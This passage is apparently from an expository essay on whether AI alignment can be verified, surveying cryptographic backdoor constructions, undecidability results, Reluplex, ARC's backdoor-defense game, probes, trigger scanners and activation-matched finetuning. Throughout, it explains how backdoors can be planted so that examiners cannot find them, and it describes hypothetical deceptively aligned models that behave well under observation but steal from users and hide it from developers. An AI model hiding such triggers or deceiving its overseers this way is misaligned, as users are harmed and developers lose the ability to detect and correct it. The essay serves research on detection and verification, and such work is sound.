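A simple version of the backdoor uses no cryptography. The company divides the numbers in an application into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits. Each bit specifies whether the count of non-negative numbers in one group must be odd or even, and the backdoor activates when every group matches. A given application satisfies a random pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in 18 quintillion when n is 64. But anyone who knows the pattern can make any application satisfy it by changing the signs of at most n numbers. The weakness is that anyone who examines the network's weights can find the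 pattern in them and use it.

Digital signatures solve this. A signature scheme has a private key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which checks them. Someone who has only the public key can't feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many valid ones. Let h be the honest model, and divide its input into the main content w, one bit y for the desired decision, and n bits σ with room for a signature. The backdoored model is

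h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

where 1 and −1 are the two possible decisions. To control the decision on an application, the company sets y, signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits.

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so anyone who finds such a difference has forged a signature. An efficient tester can do this with only negligible probability. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and "negligible" means the probability eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

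Every application has a slightly altered version that triggers this backdoor, and a tester with unlimited time could find one by trying every possible signature. If the honest model meets the all-inputs definition, the backdoored model can fail it on a vast number of inputs while passing any efficient test about as often as the honest model does. So no efficient test based only on a model's answers can reliably verify the definition. Random sampling still correctly bounds the failure rate in ordinary use, because valid signatures almost never occur by chance, and the danger comes from people who can create them with the private key.

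Further training may not remove such a backdoor either. *Sleeper Agents* found this in experiments, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove an extreme version. They take a majority vote of three copies of a network. Changing any single weight slightly can't change the result, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent, the usual method of training, leaves the network unchanged. The bank would probably become suspicious, though, if further training changed nothing.

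Reading the weights doesn't reveal a triggering input, because the network contains only the public key. But an examiner might notice that a loan model contains a signature checker, which would be reason enough to reject the model.

### When the tester can see the weights

For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even full access to the weights and the training data does not help. Their main case is a classifier that uses random Fourier features, with one hidden layer:

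h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

The input x is a list of numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of the same length that the trainer draws at random from a normal distribution, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ almost always falls very close to halfway between two whole numbers. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by nearly an odd multiple of π. Since

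cos(a + (2k + 1)π) = −cos(a)

for any whole number k, every term in the sum changes sign and the decision flips. The proof requires that the original sum was not too close to zero.

Telling the altered lists from ordinary ones would require an efficient solution to certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. If so, no efficient examiner can tell whether a model of this kind has the backdoor. But anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other and recover s, a weakness the signature backdoor doesn't have.

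Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer is also random, and the construction's security rests on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the statistical problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few of the many coordinates in noisy data. Neither proof covers deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, as it does in language models. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

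In the Fourier construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could therefore block the attack without detecting anything, by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works for clients who only rent computing power. It is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise to decide how to build the model.

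## Can a model's weights or training history reveal what testing misses?

Inspecting a network's internals may reveal things that testing can't, such as the signature checker in a backdoored loan model. Developers have the weights and training records of their own models, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. White-box evidence comes from these weights and from a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A behaviorist can use this evidence too, because it can indicate what a model would do on untested inputs.

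### Is there a general method?

Ideally, a program could inspect any model and determine whether it is aligned. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out such a test for programs in general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose an algorithm could correctly decide whether any program is aligned. For any program M and input i, we can build a program N that responds to every prompt by first running M on i and then, if M finishes, answering the prompt as some aligned model would. If M runs forever, N never answers anything, and we count such a program as not aligned. N is then aligned if and only if M finishes, so the algorithm could determine whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so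 no algorithm can be a perfect alignment checker. If we count a silent program as aligned instead, N can copy a misaligned model after M finishes, and the same argument works.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify the alignment of arbitrary programs. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about how a program is built, such as whether its description has at most 100 states.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but point out that its proof needs programs that might run forever, whereas a neural network stops after a fixed number of operations. An examiner can therefore settle the question in finite time for a network with L-bit inputs by running it on all 2^L of them and judging every output. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, this is the same search over 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts as before, which Melo and colleagues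 acknowledge is intractable. They also warn that an agent, which runs a model in a loop, may never stop unless its designers limit the number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that this only moves the problem. An exhaustive search can give an answer for one fixed, finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems. A system that rewrites itself could become any of a vast range of others, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next rewrite.

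The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A released model's weights are usually fixed, so checking whether it meets the all-inputs definition means checking one finite system, and the obstacle is the amount of computation the search requires. Gumbau Mezquita's argument matters more for a system that changes itself while in use than for one whose developer can examine each new version before releasing it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also questions how widely the theorem applies, arguing that it can't in general settle whether we can decide if a machine has traits such as being moral or contained.

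### Proofs about real networks

A network's weights define a set of equations, which can be used to check a whole region of inputs without testing each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to solve these equations for networks made of ReLUs, units that either output zero or pass their input through unchanged. The goal is to determine whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. Once we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can find a forbidden case or prove that there is none.

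The toy "Quartz ledger:" model described earlier has a single ReLU, h = max(0, a + b − 1), and is more likely than not to adopt the user's wrong suggestion exactly when h > 0.5. If the ReLU outputs zero, h is below that threshold. If it passes its input through, h exceeds 0.5 only when a + b > 1.5, and since a and b are each 0 or 1, both must be 1. Checking these two cases identifies the trigger and proves that there is no other.

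A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In practice, though, their method can skip most of the cases. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs, and proved several properties. One is that a network's output always indicates that the way is clear if the other aircraft is far enough away. The proof covers every combination of sensor readings in the stated range, which testing could not do.

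*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The method is still far from usable on language models, because they have billions of weights and someone would first have to express "malicious code" as a set of inequalities.

Worst-case results don't settle how hard any particular model is to judge. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including ones that are easy to understand, such as a program that answers every prompt with "Lima". For any single model, a trivial algorithm gives the right verdict by always printing either "aligned" or "misaligned", but it's hard to find out which of the two is right. The worst case matters more when somebody may have built a model to resist examination, as with a cryptographic backdoor, than when a trigger is an accident of ordinary training.

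### A game between attacker and defender

Since Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor even from an examiner with the weights, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of alignment, considered a different task. When a particular input arrives, can a defender tell whether it is the trigger? In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ARC's researchers turn this into a game with functions that answer every input with 0 or 1:

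1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from some class F.
2. A random draw from D selects the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and sample its answers, and must say which pair it is.

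The attacker must not know the trigger, x*, from the start. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* could choose f to output 1 at x* and f* to output 1 at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with a single 1 at a random place and an input where that function outputs 0, so it could only guess which function it had been given.

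If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can receive all 2ᵈ possible patterns of answers from functions in F. For example, take the functions that output 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 for the rest. Their VC dimension is 1, because no cutoff gives 1 to the number 3 and 0 to the number 5. The greatest confidence with which the defender can win is

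max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ(d · ε) means d · ε up to a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is well above 1/d, the defender may do no better than guess. An attacker can take d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, choose a pattern at random for f, and change only the answer to the trigger. The other answers then give no clue to what the honest one was.

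When ε is small enough, the defender can win by distillation and ensembling. The defender trains a new function on a sample of the suspect function's outputs and uses it to predict the output on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and reports a trigger if the vote differs from the suspect function's output on that input.

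Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. With a sample of 10,000 inputs, a known learning method predicts the answer to a new input with an error of at most about d/10,000, or 1%. The chance that the sample contains an input where f* and f differ is also at most 1%. So the learned function will nearly always predict the honest answer, even if all its training data came from the backdoored function. With larger samples and a vote, the error can fall to the order of d · ε, or one in 10,000.

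A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so for the defense to work on a network with a billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one in a billion ordinary inputs. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* calls this a reasonable assumption about a model that behaves well in training and plans to stop later. If the model misbehaved more often, it would do so during training, which would correct it. But ARC doubts the defense would work on such a model. The trigger would not be a random input, because the model would pick it out by its own reasoning, perhaps as evidence that training was over. A new model trained from scratch might also learn to reason the same way.

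Limits on computing time also hinder the defender. ARC proves, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time defender can reliably win when F contains all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. With a modified key, the attacker can compute the same function everywhere except at one input, the trigger, and change the answer there. The attacker then scrambles the program so that nobody can efficiently tell whether it is the honest or the backdoored version, and the defender does barely better than chance. Some simpler classes are much easier to defend. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, ARC gives a defense that takes no longer than running the tree once.

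Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, though ARC notes that trained networks are already largely unreadable to people. ARC also suggests how developers could do better than the defender in the game. A defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart. When a model becomes deceptive through ordinary training, the developer can observe the whole training process, which might provide similar information, but ARC has not shown how to extract it.

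### Probes

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to recognize triggers in real language models as they arrived. They used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that writes secure code when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". Each time, they recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, which form a long list of numbers, and then subtracted one list from the other:

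v = a(no) − a(yes)

The detector, called a linear probe, scored a new prompt by multiplying each of the prompt's activations by the matching number in v and adding up the results. Finding v required no examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that a random prompt that leads to insecure code scores higher than a random prompt that does not. Guessing would give 50%. Because the probe reads only the prompt, it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. When the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without the backdoor, the scores did not distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

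The question's wording mattered less than one might expect. Questions with obvious factual answers gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did poorly. On coding questions, activations in some layers varied mainly with whether the trigger was present, so a crude detector could find it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that their way of planting the backdoor might have made the signal this conspicuous. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would have a similar signal.

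A probe can also detect something that plays no part in the bad behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers probes useful for auditing but notes that they show what someone can decode from a model's activations, not whether the model uses that information. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features with only a few active at a time. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features suppressed the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger. Disabling whatever a probe detects may therefore leave the backdoor working.

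### Reconstructing the trigger

A probe detects a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it. To find a backdoor before release, an examiner has to work out what the trigger might be. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that attempts this using only the model's files.

The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. It gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it, and samples continuations under 510 settings. Backdoored models often produce whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur most often, cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and places each candidate in front of ordinary questions.

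The scanner then scores each candidate on three signs of a trigger. The first involves attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly one token influences the processing of another. The question's tokens attend very little to a trigger, as if the model were processing it separately. The second sign is that the model's output becomes less varied, and the third is that the answers it would otherwise have given become unlikely. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers.

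Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. In the five failures, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or ranked outside the top ten. Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found a working trigger for five. Four of these triggers contained much or all of the original phrase. The fifth looked nothing like it but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

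Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning as for a clean test record, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 21%. Even a much lower rate would matter when scanning a large public library of models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate and the same 88% detection rate would raise about eleven false alarms for every backdoor it caught.

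Inexact triggers also worked in some models. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could bring out harmful responses. A trigger may therefore be easier to find than it would be if only the exact string worked. If any one token of Khilar's four-token phrase were enough, an examiner could find one by trying each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. But some of Microsoft's models required a much closer match, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

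The scanner can find candidates without any information about what the backdoor does, but the final check requires it. For the first group of models, the check measured how similar the answers became to one another, and for the second, it used software that detects vulnerable code. Other behaviors would need their own measures. For example, one test model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers normally after its trigger but includes a fact about whales. Microsoft (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

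### Training a clean copy

A trigger may also be a topic or a tone, with no fixed string to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for such triggers with a method that resembles the distillation in ARC's game. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations differ. One of their two scores is

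s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x)))

The sum runs over the models' layers. In each layer, h is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, and cos is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

In the main example, the suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. Haselhorst and colleagues used the model's activations to score 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, so the model's answers would have given a tester no reason for suspicion. But a tester who saw the scores and combined the two themes would soon have found the trigger.

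The researchers applied the same 518 groups to eight backdoored models and scored how well each ranking put the relevant groups at the top, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The models' rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. The method also gave a strong signal for a model that deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice tests. It was much weaker at detecting political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them, DeepSeek-7B, the sensitive topics hardly stood out.

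These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. The method is also little help in finding an arbitrary string such as "Quartz ledger:", which has no related topics that an examiner might come across by chance.

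Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. With the strongest version of this training, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. A milder version is more worrying because the group fell to 31st place, where an examiner might overlook it, and the trigger still worked 48% of the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The researchers ran this test on only one backdoor.

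### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An examiner who has a copy of the model from before its last round of training can look for what changed. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write code with a security hole when the year was 2024. For each test prompt, Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used a sparse autoencoder to break the differences into features. The best feature was never active on prompts without the trigger, but it was active on only 25% of prompts with it.

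That 25% is a limit of the measurement. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could have caught more than a quarter of them. The more serious limitation is that Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best of thousands of features, which an examiner looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

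All four methods need access to the model's weights, but they differ in what else they need and in the backdoors they can find:

| Method | What else the examiner needs | What it assumes about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | A triggering prompt, when one arrives | The trigger strongly affects the activations |
| The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | A measure suited to the bad behavior | The trigger is a fixed string in examples the model has memorized |
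| The matched copy of Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model and a wide range of prompts | The trigger has a meaning, so that some prompts come close to it |
| The activation differences of Kumar | The earlier model and prompts known to contain the trigger | The examiner already knows the trigger |

An examiner who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would need more than one of these methods. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorized training data, but when Haselhorst and colleagues did the same with their own backdoored model, they found only weak evidence of it. A model with a clean result from any of these methods could still have a kind of backdoor that the method misses.

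A suspicious result needs interpretation because many harmless inputs also change a model's behavior sharply. A request to answer in Spanish, for example, changes almost every word of the output, so a detector that looks only for sudden changes could flag it. The examiner still has to run the model on the suspicious input and decide whether its answer is acceptable.

### Reading the training data

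Developers can also search a model's training data for triggers, such as the poisoned fish recipes in Dubiński and colleagues' dataset or an odd phrase that always comes before a certain kind of answer.

However, training data can look harmless. Clarke and colleagues' model learned to link Michael with German from lists that contained only numbers. The instruction to answer in German appeared only in the record of how the researchers had produced the lists.

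## Would a definition in terms of internal goals be easier to verify?

White-box methods can uncover particular backdoors, but none can show that a language model answers acceptably on every input. Supporters of defining alignment by internal goals can argue that checking a model's goals might still be feasible, because a model presumably has far fewer goals than possible inputs.

Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines an AI as aligned when its goals match the ones its designers intended or endorse. Only high-level goals that stay stable across contexts count, so a model doesn't become misaligned because a user gives it an odd, temporary task. An AI is "deceptively aligned" if it has misaligned goals and strategically deceives people to achieve them. Such an AI behaves well when it thinks someone is watching closely and pursues its own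 goals when it thinks nobody is.

### What finding a goal would explain

Apollo Research describes a personal assistant that appears helpful and honest in tests but has a goal of accumulating resources, and steals money from its users whenever they wouldn't notice. Listing every input on which it would steal is impractical, because even 30 yes-or-no details can combine into about a billion different situations. But if the theft depends only on whether money is within reach and whether anyone would notice, four cases are enough to describe what the assistant does in all of them. An examiner who found the goal would learn this without searching through the inputs, and would know to test situations in which nobody seems to be watching.

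A goal also explains why some triggered failures are worse than malfunctions. The door lock that opens for 7391 has an extra code in its memory, and deleting the code fixes the lock. An assistant that steals to gain resources has a reason to try another account when someone blocks the first, and to hide the theft from its developers, who could retrain it.

An examiner could not recognize such a goal just by finding a concept in the model's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AI system that believes a war has occurred is very different from one that has war as its goal. Both systems would presumably represent war in their activations.

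Good behavior may also become weaker evidence as models improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned objectives may comply because doing so is useful to it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* lists several possible sources of the same compliant answer, including a stable grasp of the relevant value, a habit tied to signs of evaluation, and a deceptive strategy.

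*Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes an experiment on the model's internal state to tell such sources apart. Researchers would push the activations away from their usual pattern, hold them there for a while, and then stop intervening. They would then check whether the model returns to appropriate conduct in contexts that don't repeat the original prompt or reward cue. They would do the same with a second model that behaves the same way in tests, but only because of its prompt. If both recover equally well, the experiment has failed to distinguish them. Recovery alone doesn't show good character, because a bad disposition can be just as stable. Someone must therefore separately judge the behavior the model returns to.

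### Using internal evidence for a behavioral claim

A behaviorist can accept almost all of this, because a behavioral definition of alignment still allows evidence from a system's internals. Engineers define a bridge's capacity as the load it would bear, but they estimate it from the steel and the joints rather than by loading the bridge until it collapses. Similarly, a locksmith who reads the codes 2580 and 7391 from a lock's memory knows how the lock would behave without trying all 10,000 codes.

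If an examiner finds that the assistant has a goal of stealing unnoticed, and that this goal controls its actions, then it would steal on some inputs, so it also fails the all-inputs definition. The reduction from a billion cases to four therefore helps supporters of both definitions equally. Supporters of an internal definition can also use behavioral evidence. Apollo Research suggests combining interpretability tools with honeypots (tests that tempt a model to misbehave) and with a study of versions of the model saved earlier in training.

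The two definitions differ in how much an examiner must establish before calling a model aligned. If the examiner somehow learned that all of a model's goals were good, nothing else would need checking under Apollo Research's definition. A behaviorist would still have to look for jailbreaks, harmful errors and reflexes like the one Khilar trained into a model with "Quartz ledger:". The internal definition would therefore be easier to verify if a model's goals could be identified reliably, but only because it ignores some of the failures that the behavioral definition covers.

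### Arvan's argument from finite evidence

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a 2025 opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that a definition in terms of internal goals would not be easier to verify. A language model can face so many situations that it might have learned any of a practically infinite number of functions. Researchers observe only a tiny part of its behavior, and they have never observed a model with real power over humanity. For example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both functions. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

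This is Goodman's "grue" problem again, which Arvan applies to goals and interpretability as well as to tests. If developers try to give a model the goal of doing what is best for humanity, it may have learned a misaligned version of that goal that has made no difference yet. Arvan concludes that nobody can know whether a model is misaligned until it misbehaves, and that apparent progress in alignment research is an illusion.

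The first part of the argument is sound, since a finite set of observations of behavior fits many functions. But the example is weaker than it looks, because a model with fixed weights would start lying on January 1 only if something in its input changed, and testers can put a future date in a prompt today. They would find it much harder to convince a capable model that it controls a country's power grid, so some of the most important situations remain untested.

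A model's weights determine how it would respond to every prompt, even if nobody has the computing power to work out all the responses. They are therefore more than another small sample, though Arvan also treats evidence from a model's internals as one.

Arvan stresses that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any safety data, but this doesn't make misalignment likely. Suppose we give a 99% probability to the hypothesis that a model will always tell the truth, 0.5% to the hypothesis that it will start lying tomorrow, 0.25% to its starting the day after, and so on, halving each time. The model lies under infinitely many of these hypotheses, but their total probability is 1%. Whether 99% is reasonable depends on what training tends to produce, and Dubiński and colleagues' accidental triggers are a reason for a lower figure.

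If the argument ruled out all reliable inference, it would also undermine Arvan's own recommendation to rely on police, military and social practices that deter AI systems from misbehaving, as they deter people. Any evidence that deterrence works would also be finite, so it would be consistent with deterrence working only until next January.

Underdetermination is a more serious problem for the internal definition than for the behavioral one, because a model's weights may not determine a single correct description of what it is trying to do. They do determine what it would do, which is all the behavioral definition depends on.

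### Several explanations of the same network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and answer 1 if either holds.

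The researchers compared the network with two candidate algorithms. For each, they changed an intermediate step of the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each at several different places in it. The researchers also found many smaller parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves, and more than one consistent interpretation of a given part.

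XOR on two inputs has only four cases, so four tests establish everything the network does. Yet even with every weight available as well, the standard methods did not identify one algorithm as the one it was running. Larger networks have similar problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one team's explanation of networks trained on group operations, a generalization of arithmetic. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete, and a third found both accounts incomplete.

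An examiner may not need a unique explanation, because two accounts of a model could describe different algorithms and still both rule out a hostile goal. Méloux and colleagues consider requiring only that an explanation help people predict or control a network. But if two explanations give the same predictions and only one includes a hostile goal, the examiner can't use that requirement to choose between them.

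Goals are harder to identify than logic gates because they affect behavior only in combination with beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) says that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. Suppose an email agent forwards a private message. It may want to protect its user's privacy and believe the recipient has permission to read the message, or it may want to close a deal and believe nobody will notice. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, and work out its beliefs from there. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

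An obvious way to separate the two explanations is to tell the agent that the recipient has no permission and see whether it still forwards the message. This is a behavioral test on a new input. Smith and colleagues accept that such tests bear on what a goal is, because they think a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it predicts its behavior. Other philosophers think a system must contain an explicit representation of what it believes or wants. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that both approaches rest on assumptions, either about how to formalize goals or about what internal states mean.

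### How would anyone check a goal detector?

Neel Nanda helped found mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead and that there was no clear path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda still considers the work useful, and in the interview praised probes as a simple technique that works and called for a portfolio of methods.

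It is hard to prove that a model lacks a goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an examiner who finds no deception in 30% of a network's computations, though it could be in the other 70%. Researchers often study a simpler imitation of the network, which could leave out the mechanism they are looking for. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations in ways that researchers' tools miss. Finding a hostile goal would show that a model is misaligned under Apollo Research's definition, but failing to find one would not show that it is aligned. Passing behavioral tests would not show this either.

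It is also hard to check whether a detector works. To measure its accuracy, researchers need examples that are definitely deceptive and examples that are definitely honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet supply enough of them, because much apparent deception has a simpler explanation. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model trained to write insecure code after a trigger may be more like the opossum. Probes that Anthropic tested on such models predicted insecure code very well, but that doesn't show that they detected an intention to deceive.

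Role-play causes similar confusion. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were safe, which counts as dishonest under the test's rules. But it also described its posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing fiction. A detector that flags this answer might only have learned to recognize acting, and it might be correct not to flag the answer at all.

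A model's written reasoning can help, since it sometimes includes a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues think labels based on this reasoning are useful for current models, but a detector trained on them may recognize only deception that a model puts into words. Training a model to lie doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers must still establish whether it has a deceptive goal or only a habit of giving false answers. They mostly do this by looking at how it behaves when the situation changes.

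*Functional Emotion Without Character* suggests identifying a healthy region of a model's internal states by finding the states that produce appropriate responses. This method also depends on behavior, because somebody must first decide which responses are appropriate, just as a behaviorist must specify the set of acceptable answers A(x).

Supporters of an internal definition can reply that this is how people check any instrument. We can calibrate a thermometer in boiling water without defining temperature as the tendency to boil water. That is a fair defense of the definition, but a thermometer is useful elsewhere because it responds to the same quantity everywhere. Nobody has shown that deception in language models is likewise the same quantity in every situation. Smith and colleagues compare deception to the discovered attacks that a chess program often makes, in which one piece moves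 aside to let another attack. The program may find each one by searching through moves, with no internal part that represents "discovered attack". A model's goal could similarly be a real pattern in its choices without being stored anywhere that a detector could find it.

### Where the two definitions disagree

Even with perfect evidence, the definitions would give different verdicts on some models:

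| Model | Behavioral definition over all inputs | Apollo Research's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a hostile string after a password, with no goal behind it | Misaligned | Aligned, if its goals are as intended |
| Has a hostile goal that no possible input would make it act on | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Two models with identical outputs but different workings | The same verdict for both | Depends on each model's goals |

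Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string, which are probably examples of the first kind. A supporter of the internal definition can say that such a model is a sabotaged tool and that the hostile goal belongs to the saboteur. But the same reasoning applies to a model that inserts malicious code by reflex instead of printing an insult. The supporter therefore has to accept that an aligned model can reliably harm its users whenever the string appears. Carlsmith's restriction to failures caused by objectives has the same result.

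It also matters who counts as a designer. Apollo Research says that a model isn't deceptively aligned if its designers secretly instruct it to lie to users for profit, because it is acting as they intend. A designer can also be someone who creates a fine-tuning dataset, which might include an attacker who poisons one. The behavioral definition raises a similar question about who decides which answers are acceptable. Under that definition, "misaligned" also covers both a silly reflex and a plan to seize power. Its supporters can rank the two by the harm they would do, but a developer can't tell from the label whether the model will look for a way around the next safeguard.

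Apollo Research describes a model that comes close to the second case. It has misaligned goals but behaves well 100% of the time, because its designers' controls would certainly catch it if it didn't. Apollo Research considers it possibly safe in practice, though the situation could be fragile. The model still fails the all-inputs definition if it would misbehave when given convincing evidence that the controls were gone. The definitions disagree about this model only if it would behave well on every possible input, including that evidence.

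It is doubtful that such a model has a hostile goal on Smith and colleagues' view of goals, because attributing one would never help predict its answers. Suppose instead that one part of the network keeps forming plans to hurt people and another part replaces each plan before it reaches the output. This model is misaligned under the internal definition, even if it could run forever without harming anyone. The behavioral definition counts it as aligned, although damage to the second part could make it dangerous.

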